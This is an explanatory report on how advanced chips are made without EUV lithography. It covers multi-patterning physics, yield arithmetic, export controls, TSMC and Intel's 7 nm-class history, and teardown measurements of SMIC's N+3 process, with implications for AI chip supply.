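# Making leading-edge chips without EUV lithography, and what it means for AI compute supply

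## What makes a chip leading-edge, and what EUV does

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on a computer chip, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Factories that make today's most advanced processors, including the processors used to train and run large AI models, depend on it. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. They do have the previous generation of equipment, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which focuses 193 nm light through a film of water. How good a chip can a factory make with that older equipment, and how many can it make?

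Chips made without EUV can be quite good, but they are expensive to make. TSMC in Taiwan and Intel in the United States both mass-produced "7 nm-class" chips before they adopted EUV, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does so without EUV now. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that does use EUV. N+3 reaches about four-fifths of the density they give for TSMC's 5 nm generation. Reaching this density without EUV takes extra manufacturing steps, makes the chips less energy-efficient and probably lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker,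 2026) think further advances without EUV are unlikely to make economic sense.

For AI, the cost of a chip matters at least as much as its density, because cost limits how many chips a country can make. Cost is also much harder to observe. Anyone can buy a phone and cut open its processor to measure the density, but only the manufacturer knows its yields and costs.

### Printing one layer

A factory builds chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The transistors go at the bottom, and many layers of copper wiring go on top. To pattern a layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer (ASML, *Lithography principles*). The scanner moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. A chemical developer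 then removes part of the resist, and the factory etches the wafer or adds material through the openings. The next layer must line up with this one to within a few nanometres, an accuracy engineers call overlay.

The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion scanners reach 1.35 by using water, which bends light more strongly. The remaining term, k1, covers everything else that affects the result, such as illumination angle, mask design and resist quality. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but ASML puts its physical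 limit at 0.25.

That limit comes from diffraction at the mask, so no improvement in resist can get around it. A row of evenly spaced lines splits the light into several beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. At the wafer, the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by the wavelength divided by the pitch. The lens has to catch at least two beams, because a single beam produces an even grey with no lines in it. The lens can accept a difference in sines of at most twice its numerical aperture, so the smallest pitch is the wavelength divided by twice the aperture, and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / aperture.

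For DUV immersion, a practical k1 of 0.28 gives a half-pitch of 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. The finest pitch from a single exposure is therefore about 80 nm, and even at the physical limit it would be a little over 71 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in a group of middle wiring layers in the Huawei processor, which chipmakers design to be at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

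EUV scanners in volume use have an aperture of only 0.33. At the same k1 of 0.28, they would print a half-pitch of about 11.5 nm, or a pitch of 23 nm. EUV production generally runs at a higher k1, but even 0.4 would give a pitch of about 33 nm. The wavelength is about 14 times shorter than in DUV, but the aperture is about four times smaller, so resolution improves by a factor of about 3.5. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives an aperture of 0.55 for the company's newest EUV machines, the "High NA" series, which recovers some of the loss.

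The short wavelength also makes the machines hard to build. To produce the 13.5 nm light, a carbon dioxide laser strikes a droplet of tin and turns it into plasma, which gives off the light, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Glass and air absorb that light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The optics company ZEISS supplies the mirrors, which are smooth to less than one atom's thickness, according to ASML. If a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high.

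In a 7 nm-class chip, the transistor gates repeat about every 57 nm and the finest wires about every 40 nm. An EUV scanner can print either pattern in one exposure, but a DUV scanner needs multi-patterning, a sequence of extra exposures, coatings and etches that produces a finer pitch than the scanner can print directly. At these dimensions, EUV mainly saves steps. Most layers in a chip are coarse enough for DUV, and factories that own EUV machines still use DUV for them.

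### Node names and measured dimensions

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and sell it under a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". Decades ago the number roughly matched a real length on the chip, but it no longer does. TSMC's N6, for example, belongs to the 7 nm family, but Ahmad and Wagner found a gate pitch of 57 nm, and its tightest wires are about 40 nm apart. Companies also choose their own names, so one firm's 10 nm can be about as dense as another's 7 nm. Any comparison of what factories can do with and without EUV therefore has to start from measurements.

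Whether a chip is leading-edge depends mostly on four measurements. Designers assemble a processor from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit side by side in rows of equal height. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, determines how wide a cell has to be. The cell height determines how many rows fit on the chip. The metal pitch, the spacing of the wires above the transistors, limits how many connections can cross a cell. For example, N6 cells are 240 nm tall, which leaves room for six wires at a 40 nm pitch. Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), combines the effects of the other three.

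Any one of these measures can easily mislead on its own. The tightest wires in SMIC's N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, while Intel's 18A process, which uses EUV and is generations ahead, has shipped with a looser pitch of 36 nm. Yet Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38% below that of Intel's densest 18A cells. Intel's wires can be further apart because 18A supplies power to its transistors from the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front.

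Density needs a standard recipe as well, because some circuits pack more tightly than others. The usual one, which Ahmad and Wagner call the Bohr metric, takes two common cells and weights them:

density = 0.6 × (density of a NAND2 gate) + 0.4 × (density of a scan flip-flop)

A NAND2 gate is a simple logic circuit of four transistors. A scan flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores one bit. In N6, a NAND2 cell is three gate pitches (171 nm) wide and 240 nm tall, which gives a density of about 97 MTr/mm². The flip-flop is denser, at roughly 123 MTr/mm², and the weighted average of the two is the published 107.7. N+3 has the same gate pitch, but its cells are 228 nm tall, and this 12 nm (5%) reduction in height accounts for its entire density advantage over N6 on this measure, 113.4 MTr/mm² or 5% more.

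TSMC's N3P, the process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, reaches about 224 MTr/mm², according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is about twice N+3's density. Densities that a company calculates by its own method are not comparable with these figures. For example, Huawei's roadmap lists 155 MTr/mm² for its 2025 phone chips, before any stacking of dies, while the weighted formula gives 113.4 for the process they use.

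Even a fair density figure is an upper bound, since a real design also needs room for wiring and memory. It doesn't measure how fast the transistors switch at a given voltage, how much power they draw, or how many of the finished chips work.

### Die size and yield

Each rectangle of silicon that the factory cuts from a wafer is a die. Some dies fail because a particle or a flaw in a pattern has broken a circuit. If such defects fall at random, with an average density D, then a die of area A catches D × A of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

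Y = exp(−D × A)

where Y is the yield. Because the area sits in the exponent, large dies suffer far more than small ones.

Epoch AI gives an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor. SMIC does not publish its yields, but if 70% of these dies work, the formula gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die, near the largest that a scanner can print, would have 2.1 defects on average and a yield of about 12%. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 460 of the small dies or 65 of the large ones, so it would produce around 320 working phone processors or about eight working AI dies.

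The lack of EUV hurts large dies most, because each extra coating, exposure and etch can add defects. Suppose the added steps raise the defect density by a fifth. The phone chip's yield would fall from 70% to 65%, which a manufacturer could accept, but the large die's yield would fall from 12% to 8%, a loss of a third of the output. A phone that sells in the millions is therefore weak evidence that the same factory can make big AI chips at an acceptable cost.

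The formula is rough and tends to underestimate yield for large dies. Real defects cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than evenly spread defects would. Designers of AI chips also include spare cores and switch off faulty ones, so many dies that the formula counts as lost are still usable. The formula can also overestimate yield, because it covers only random defects, and a misaligned layer can ruin a whole region of the wafer.

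A designer can also make the dies smaller. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At the defect density in the example above, that change would raise the yield of each die from about 18% to 35%, but each chip would have less silicon to do the computing.

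### Inside an AI chip

People use "chip" to mean either a single die or the finished product, which in AI usually contains several dies. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and feed it to the logic dies. The logic dies and HBM stacks normally sit on an interposer, a thin base with very dense wiring that carries data between them. The whole assembly is called the package.

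A logic die can be no larger than about 850 mm², so companies that want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A shortage of any one part delays the whole product, and Epoch AI considers memory, which SMIC does not make, the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Better lithography would do little to ease the memory shortage in the short run.

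Because AI chips differ so much in computing power, counting units can be misleading. Forecasters often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Both speeds exclude gains from skipping zeros. For chips that don't support the 8-bit format, such as the Ascend 910C, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds instead and divides by the H100's 989 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a million of them would count as about 500,000 H100e.

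The H100e unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. The 950DT moves data to and from its memory about as fast as an H100 does, and that can matter more for some work, such as generating text one word at a time. H100e can therefore understate how useful the chip is for such work. It can also overstate the chip's usefulness, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. An H100e total is best read as theoretical computing capacity.

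### What China may import

As of late 2026, Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, and DUV immersion machines require an export licence. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The EU's list of controlled goods, in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), covers scanners with a wavelength below 193 nm, which includes EUV, and any that can print features of 45 nm or less. Immersion scanners fall just outside that limit, at 50 nm, because the EU formula for feature size fixes k1 at 0.35. The Dutch government covers them under its own rule. According to ASML (2024), the rule first applied to the NXT:2000i and later models and now extends to the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. The Government of the Netherlands, in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), says that it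 decides case by case and that the measure is "not an export ban". The rule does not cover older "dry" DUV scanners, which print without water. The United States has separate controls on chipmaking equipment.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that it would target immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales are at risk, which suggests how much equipment China still buys. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over those sales unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill was still pending in early December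 2026.

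## TSMC's 7 nm and Intel's 10 nm: advanced chips made without EUV

TSMC and Intel each designed a 7 nm-class process before EUV machines were ready for mass production, so both had to make patterns about twice as fine as a DUV scanner can print in a single exposure. TSMC began volume production of its process, N7, in April 2018. Intel called its version 10 nm and planned to ship chips in 2016, but in 2018 it was still trying to get enough of them to work. Both companies used immersion lithography and the same multi-patterning methods, so comparing them helps separate the difficulties of DUV from those of Intel's own plans.

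### Dividing a printed pitch

The most direct way to get below the 80 nm limit is to split a pattern between two masks. The factory prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film under the resist, coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two patterns with an 80 nm pitch make one with a 40 nm pitch. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, and a third round would reduce the pitch to about 27 nm.

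This method works for almost any shape, but it depends heavily on accurate overlay. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 4 nm too far to the right, every line has a 24 nm gap on one side and a 16 nm gap on the other.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that error, because both sets of lines come from one exposure:

1. The factory prints temporary lines, called cores or mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims them to a width of 20 nm.
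2. It coats the wafer with an even film 20 nm thick, which covers the cores and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the tops of the cores and from the floor. Film remains on the sides of the cores, where it is much deeper from top to bottom.
4. It removes the cores, and each one leaves two thin walls behind.
5. It etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

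The walls are 40 nm apart, half the printed pitch. Their width depends on the film's thickness, which factories can control more tightly than the width of a printed line.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. The factory starts with two stacked temporary layers. It makes walls at a 40 nm pitch in the upper layer, etches their pattern into the lower one, and uses the resulting lines as cores for a second set of walls at a 20 nm pitch. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*, Intel used this method to make its transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. Intel printed cores at a 136 nm pitch, which gave walls at 68 nm and then fins at 34 nm. This took three more etches and one more deposition than SADP, but no extra exposure.

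SAQP is an easy way to make plain parallel lines. The resolution limit applies only to what the scanner prints, so it doesn't stop a factory from making lines at 20 nm. Turning those lines into a circuit is harder.

### Cut masks, overlay and uneven lines

Walls form all the way around each core, so SADP and SAQP produce long, narrow loops. A circuit needs separate wires that start and stop in particular places. To make them, the factory prints another pattern, the cut mask, which opens small windows over the unwanted pieces so that an etch can remove them. (In some wiring layers the factory blocks pieces instead of cutting them, but the problem is the same.) A single exposure can't print windows much closer together than about 80 nm, so a layer with crowded cuts needs two or more cut masks, and these extra exposures can offset the ones that SAQP saves on the lines.

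The cuts also bring back the overlay problem. If a line is 20 nm wide in a pattern with a 40 nm pitch, a 40 nm cut window centred on it can shift by 10 nm before it leaves a sliver of the line uncut or cuts into the next line. At a 20 nm pitch, with the line and window also half as wide, the margin is 5 nm. Errors in the size of the window and the position of the line also use up part of that margin. A leftover sliver can join two wires that should be separate, and a partly cut neighbouring wire can break or carry too little current. The vertical connections between layers have similar margins, since each has to land on its own wire and stay clear of the next.

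The lines may be unevenly spaced even without any overlay error. If the cores in the SADP example are 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, the gap where each core stood is also 22 nm, and the gap between neighbouring cores shrinks to 18 nm. For SAQP at a final pitch of 20 nm, a printed core 30 nm wide and two films of 10 nm would make every gap 10 nm. If the core is 2 nm too wide, one gap in four grows to 12 nm and another shrinks to 8 nm. The same 2 nm error therefore changes the affected gaps by 20% with SAQP, compared with 10% in the SADP example.

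Factories often fill such gaps with metal, so uneven gaps become wires of uneven width. Ahmad and Wagner saw this in SMIC's N+3, where the narrowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide. Narrower wires have more resistance, which slows signals, and narrower spaces between wires make short circuits more likely. A chip can therefore fail because it is too slow or leaks too much current, even if none of its wires are broken.

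### Where TSMC stopped and Intel went on

The two companies' choices differed most in the wiring. The table gives WikiChip Fuse's pitches and methods for both, with those for N7 taken from *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells*. Metal layers are numbered upwards from the transistors, starting at M0.

| Layer | TSMC N7 | Intel 10 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 nm, SAQP | 34 nm, SAQP |
| Gates | 57 nm, SADP | 54 nm, SADP |
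| M0 | 40 nm, SADP | 40 nm, SAQP |
| M1 | 40 nm, SADP | 36 nm, SAQP |
| M2 to M4 | 40 nm, SADP | 44 nm, SADP |
| M5 | 76 nm, one exposure | 52 nm, SADP |

TSMC stopped shrinking its wires at 40 nm so that it could keep using double patterning for them. Going below 40 nm required either SAQP or three rounds of exposure and etching, according to Semiconductor Digest (2017). TSMC did use SAQP for the fins, whose regular grid suits the method well. Intel used it for the fins and the two lowest wiring layers. According to the chip-design software company Cadence, no earlier logic chip had three SAQP layers. Before Intel announced the process, the Semiconductor Digest writer had thought that SAQP would be "really ambitious" for the wiring.

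TSMC also took smaller steps. The pitch of its tightest wires went from 64 nm in its 16 nm process to 42 nm in a short-lived 10 nm process, and then to 40 nm in N7. WikiChip Fuse describes the 10 nm process as a stepping stone on which TSMC could learn. Intel went from 52 nm to 36 nm in one generation, according to TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018), a teardown of one of the first 10 nm chips. Intel's density rose by a factor of 2.7 in that one step, while TSMC's rose by a factor of about 3.3 over two steps, or roughly 1.8 per step if the two steps were equal.

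Intel's 10 nm process was about 10% denser than TSMC's N7. TechInsights put Intel's density at 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, and WikiChip Fuse calculated 91.2 million for N7. Little of Intel's lead came from smaller dimensions. Its cells were 272 nm tall and TSMC's were 240 nm, and a cell one gate pitch wide took up about 7% more area in Intel's process than in N7.

Intel made up the difference with new layouts. It put the electrical contact for a gate directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side (a design called contact over active gate). It also separated neighbouring cells with one dummy gate instead of the two used in earlier processes. TSMC didn't make this second change until N6, a later version of its N7 process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* attributes N6's 18% gain in density to it.

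Another ambitious part of Intel's layout was fitting three of the 36 nm wires exactly across two gates (3 × 36 = 2 × 54), which gives designers more freedom in connecting a cell. Ahmad and Wagner note that Intel has since gone back to one wire per gate in its EUV processes.

Narrow wires also forced Intel to change materials. An electron in copper travels about 40 nm between collisions, so in a wire narrower than that it hits the sides more often, and resistance rises. A copper wire also needs a lining to stop copper from leaking out, and the lining takes up a growing share of the wire as the wire shrinks. Intel switched to cobalt in M0 and M1. Cobalt has nearly four times the resistivity of copper in bulk, but both effects raise its resistance less, and current is less likely to push its atoms out of place. Intel would have faced the same problem with EUV, because wires this narrow behave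 the same way electrically whichever machine prints them.

### Why Intel was late

Intel first blamed multi-patterning for its 10 nm delays in July 2015, when it moved volume production from the second half of 2016 to the second half of 2017, according to *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). The date then slipped to 2018. Intel shipped small numbers of a 10 nm laptop chip called Cannon Lake, and TechInsights took one apart. In April 2018, however, Intel moved volume production to 2019, and by July it promised 10 nm computers for the 2019 holiday season.

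In Intel's *Earnings Call Transcript 2018* (2018), Brian Krzanich, then the company's chief executive, blamed the April delay on the lack of EUV and "the amount of multi-patterning and the effects of that on defects". Some features needed four, five or six layers of patterning. He also blamed Intel's goal of raising density by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.4 for its previous process and 1.5 to 2.0 for a typical competitor. "We think we bit off a little too much in this case," he said. When an analyst suggested that the circuit designs might be at fault, Krzanich disagreed, saying that the chips Intel was shipping worked.

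Three months later, Murthy Renduchintala, who ran Intel's technology group, again cited aggressive scaling, along with the difficulty of "delivering on all the revolutionary modules", according to CDRinfo's *Intel Claims Progress on 10nm Yields But Pushes back Release Schedule* (2018). A module is a group of process steps that makes one part of the chip. Renduchintala did not say which modules were causing trouble.

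Two Intel executives later gave different accounts of why the company went without EUV. Ann Kelleher, who took over process development in 2020, told Cutress (2022), in *AnandTech Interview with Dr. Ann Kelleher*, that EUV wasn't ready when Intel defined 10 nm, and that by the time it was, the design of the process left no room for it. Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, called the failure to order EUV machines "a fundamental mistake" in an interview quoted in *What happened to Intel?*, and said that Intel had been betting against the technology. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, he said part of the reason was that Intel liked to reuse equipment from one generation to the next, its engineers knew how to do quadruple patterning, and some of them saw no need for "that crazy EUV stuff".

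The dates support Kelleher's explanation of the original delay. Nobody had EUV in volume production in 2016, when Intel meant to start 10 nm production. Even in 2018, TSMC was still working on the light source's power and stability and on mask defects, according to its *2018 Annual Report*. Ordering machines earlier could have helped Intel move past 10 nm sooner, but it couldn't have kept the 2016 launch on schedule.

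The lack of EUV can't explain the gap between the two companies, because TSMC didn't have it either. By the end of 2018, TSMC had received more than 40 finished designs for N7 and had increased production faster than for any earlier process. According to TSMC's website, N7 brought in 22% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2019. Yields also seem to have been good. A TSMC chart of N7's progress used a baseline of 0.09 defects per square centimetre, according to WikiChip Fuse. If N7 achieved that, the simple yield formula gives about 49% for an 800 mm² die. A factory can evidently use a lot of multi-patterning and still make large dies.

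So Intel's targets must have mattered a lot, but it's hard to say which of them did the most harm, because Intel has not published the yield data that would show this. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* blames quadruple patterning, cobalt and contact over active gate together, and says the process took three years to fix. That is plausible and fits Renduchintala's remark, but it is an outsider's reading. When Cutress asked about cobalt, ruthenium and contact over active gate, Kelleher said only that Intel had dropped one or two of the most difficult features and learned to make the others work.

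### Why both companies then adopted EUV

TSMC introduced EUV gradually. Its first EUV process, N7+, used EUV for a few critical layers and entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019. Ahmad and Wagner say Huawei was the only N7+ customer. N6 followed, using EUV on more layers but keeping its design rules compatible with N7's so that customers could move their existing designs to it. According to WikiChip Fuse, each layer made with EUV needed one mask instead of two to four.

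TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* says that N6 could make the same products as N7 with better yield and in less time because it needed fewer masks. TSMC was selling N6, however, and wrote this before volume production began. The first results were more modest, with TSMC (2019) saying in October 2019 that yields on N7+ were similar to those on N7. Still, matching a mature process within months of starting production was a good result for a new kind of machine.

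TSMC did not say how many days or dollars the change saved per wafer. If one DUV pass, with its etching and deposition, costs one unit and an EUV pass costs two and a half, EUV saves money where it replaces three or four DUV passes but loses money where it replaces only two.

EUV also shortens production time. Industry analysts usually put the number of EUV layers at about four in N7+ and up to 14 in TSMC's 5 nm process, N5. If EUV replaces three masks with one on each of these layers, and each mask adds a day and a half in the factory, a 7 nm wafer would need eight fewer masks and finish 12 days sooner. At 5 nm the saving would be up to 28 masks and six weeks. These assumptions are rough, but they show why EUV was useful at 7 nm and much harder to do without at 5 nm. Faster production also helps engineers improve yield, because they find out sooner whether a change has worked.

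The wires were getting finer too. Before N5 went into production, WikiChip Fuse estimated that N5's tightest wire pitch would be about 30 nm. Printing such wires with DUV would have required SAQP, which TSMC had avoided for wiring at 7 nm, but EUV could print them in one exposure. TSMC and Samsung both still used DUV multi-patterning in their 5 nm processes, where WikiChip lists double-patterned immersion layers alongside EUV ones.

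Intel planned to start using EUV in the process after 10 nm, which it called 7 nm and later renamed Intel 4. It also went back to its earlier scaling target of 2.4. Kelleher told Cutress that EUV made the process simpler and removed the need for some of the "tricks" Intel had used to reach small dimensions. On the April 2018 call, an analyst asked why Intel didn't give up on 10 nm and go straight to 7 nm. Krzanich answered that the lessons of 10 nm would carry over, and that Intel could use about 80% of its equipment for either generation.

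He also said he did not expect the same kind of trouble at 7 nm. But in July 2020 Intel announced a delay to that process too (Fortune, 2020), even though it had switched to EUV and set an easier target. This is another reason to doubt that the lack of EUV machines explains all of the problems at 10 nm.

### Could DUV have gone further?

Neither company reached a physical limit. SAQP can in principle make lines at half the pitch of N7's wires, and Intel did eventually get its 10 nm process into volume production. People in the industry have also underestimated DUV. Gelsinger told Stratechery in February 2022 that China "can't be below 10", and the interviewer added that this was because it couldn't get EUV. Later that year, SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips. SMIC's N+3 is now about 12% denser than Intel's long-delayed 10 nm process. Angstronomics' *The Truth of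 TSMC 5nm* said that shrinking the lowest wiring layers beyond N7 would require EUV. SMIC has made N+3's 32.5 nm wires with DUV, so that claim was a judgement about what was sensible to manufacture.

But the two histories are weak evidence of how far DUV can go at a bearable cost, because neither company had a reason to find out. TSMC had a cheaper way to make its tightest layers within about a year of starting N7, so it never had to make a 5 nm-class chip with DUV in volume, and there are no yield or cost figures from such an attempt. Intel's experience gives some indication of the drawbacks of using SAQP for wiring, but they can't be separated from those of cobalt and the new layouts.

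Both companies also worked under much better conditions than a Chinese factory has today. They could buy the latest scanners, etchers and measuring equipment, and call in the suppliers' engineers when something went wrong. TSMC had many customers, with more than 100 designs for N7 by the end of 2019, and each new product gave it more wafers to learn from. Intel still had a profitable older process, 14 nm, and told investors that improvements had raised the performance of its 14 nm chips by more than 70%. Those improvements gave it more time, and it could afford to leave new 10 nm equipment idle, whereas a company without that income might have had to give up.

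Multi-patterning depends especially on access to servicing, because accurate overlay requires scanners in excellent condition. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) cites an estimate of 350 advanced Western lithography tools operating in China, which the Senate's version of the MATCH Act would cut off from ASML's servicing. TSMC and Intel never had to do multi-patterning on scanners that the manufacturer no longer maintained.

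Sohail (2026), in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise*, reports that the head of ZEISS doubts that multi-patterning with low yields can be viable in the long run. ZEISS makes the mirrors for EUV machines, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but TSMC's choices support the same conclusion for any company that can buy EUV. For a Chinese chipmaker, however, the alternative to an expensive DUV chip may be no advanced chip at all, and its customers, or the state, may be willing to pay far more per working die than TSMC's customers would.

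## SMIC's N+3 process and the Kirin 9030

Unlike TSMC and Intel, which could switch to EUV when multi-patterning became too awkward, SMIC has had to keep shrinking its 7 nm process with DUV machines, through versions called N+1, N+2 and N+3. SMIC uses the newest, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Two firms have taken that chip apart, so its dimensions are fairly well known. SMIC's yields and costs are much less certain, because nearly all the published figures come from anonymous sources or analysts' models.

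### From N+1 to N+3

TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* (2022) gave the first physical evidence that SMIC had a 7 nm process. The chip measured 19.3 mm², and MinerVa, which sold the miner, said production had begun in July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022). A chip this small is an easy first product because even with one defect per square centimetre, about 11 times TSMC's baseline for N7, the simple yield formula gives a yield of 82%. Mining chips also need little memory, and TechInsights thought the process might be a step towards a "true" 7 nm process with dense memory cells.

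N+2, which Huawei used for the Kirin 9000S processor in its 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, was a harder test. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that the process has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. They thought SMIC could run it on ASML's NXT:1980i scanners, the model TSMC had used to bring N7 to over 100,000 wafers a month. They also compared a small Arm processor core in the Kirin 9000S with the identical core in a 2022 Qualcomm chip made on a newer Samsung process, and found about the same speed and power consumption. The shared core design makes this a fairly direct comparison of the two processes, although Samsung's process was not a strong one.

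Patel and his co-authors also predicted that N+3 would arrive in 2025 or 2026 as a true 5 nm process, with a density above 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, before moving to N+3 in late 2025. N+3 arrived on time, but its density was at least 13% below the prediction.

### The two teardowns

*SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), the first published analysis, settled a debate over whether the Kirin 9030 used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. It found that the chip used N+3, a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm process that was still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights released the detailed measurements only to its subscribers.

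Ahmad and Wagner published their analysis in June 2026. They cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030's cores and memory and photographed them with an electron microscope. A slice across the fins shows the even-numbered wiring layers, and a slice across the gates shows the odd-numbered ones. They did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a chip that TSMC makes on N6 for phones costing about $100. The table gives their main results. Most of the N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes they report, and its density assumes that N+2 cells had the same layouts as N+3 cells.

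| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm, SAQP | 40 nm, SADP |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm, SADP | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm, SADP | 40 nm, SADP |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm, SADP |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

These numbers come from a handful of slices, so differences of a nanometre or two mean little. For example, the N6 sample's M2 wires measured about 43 nm apart, probably because the wiring was sparse there. The 57 nm figure for M1 may also be wrong, since WikiChip Fuse lists 40 nm for that layer in N7, the process from which TSMC derived N6.

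The pitches show that SMIC is running its scanners close to their limits. With double patterning, wires 38 nm apart need cores printed 76 nm apart, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27, close to the physical limit of 0.25. Double patterning could not produce the 32.5 nm wires, because a DUV scanner can't print cores 65 nm apart. With quadruple patterning, SMIC can print the cores 130 nm apart, well within the scanner's range. But the resulting trenches for the M0 copper narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above, and the lining takes up much of the space there. Some narrowing is deliberate, since it helps the copper fill the trench without gaps.

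Between N+2 and N+3, the gate pitch and the cell height each shrank by 9.5%, so a cell takes up 18% less area. These measurements contradict the earlier article *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, in which Tom's Hardware took TechInsights' wording to mean that the transistor dimensions had hardly changed. The Kirin 9030's middle-sized processor cores are about 22% smaller than the Kirin 9020's, with almost the same design, and a 128-kilobyte block of shared cache is 18% smaller. Huawei kept the die at about 140 mm² and used the space it saved for an extra processor core, two more graphics units and larger caches.

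N+3's improvement in memory was partly catching up, because N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell is about the size of those in TSMC's N7 and N6.

### How SMIC gained density

Much of N+3's density comes from rearranging the cells. Chipmakers call this design-technology co-optimisation, which means adjusting circuit layouts and the manufacturing process to suit each other. SMIC used three main measures.

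The first is to build each transistor with only two fins, down from three or four in early processes of this kind. Fewer fins make a cell shorter, but they also carry less current, so the transistor takes longer to charge the wires connected to it. SMIC recovers some of the current by making the fins about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times in the N6 sample. Taller, thinner fins are more fragile and harder to etch evenly.

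SMIC also puts gate contacts over the transistor's active region, as Intel did in its 10 nm process. This makes cells shorter, but a misplaced contact is more likely to touch the transistor's other terminals.

Finally, like Intel, SMIC puts only one dummy gate between cells, an arrangement called a single diffusion break. This makes the transistors on either side affect each other's electrical behaviour more, so SMIC has to control the process tightly and give chip designers accurate models of the effect.

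TSMC's N6 already has two-fin cells and single diffusion breaks, but it doesn't put contacts over the active gate. Placing contacts there helps explain how N+3's cells can be 12 nm shorter than N6's.

N6 also lets designers use dense two-fin cells for most of a chip and faster three-fin cells where timing is critical. N+3 seems to lack this option. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core. They think this is because SMIC has few customers and China's chip-design software is limited.

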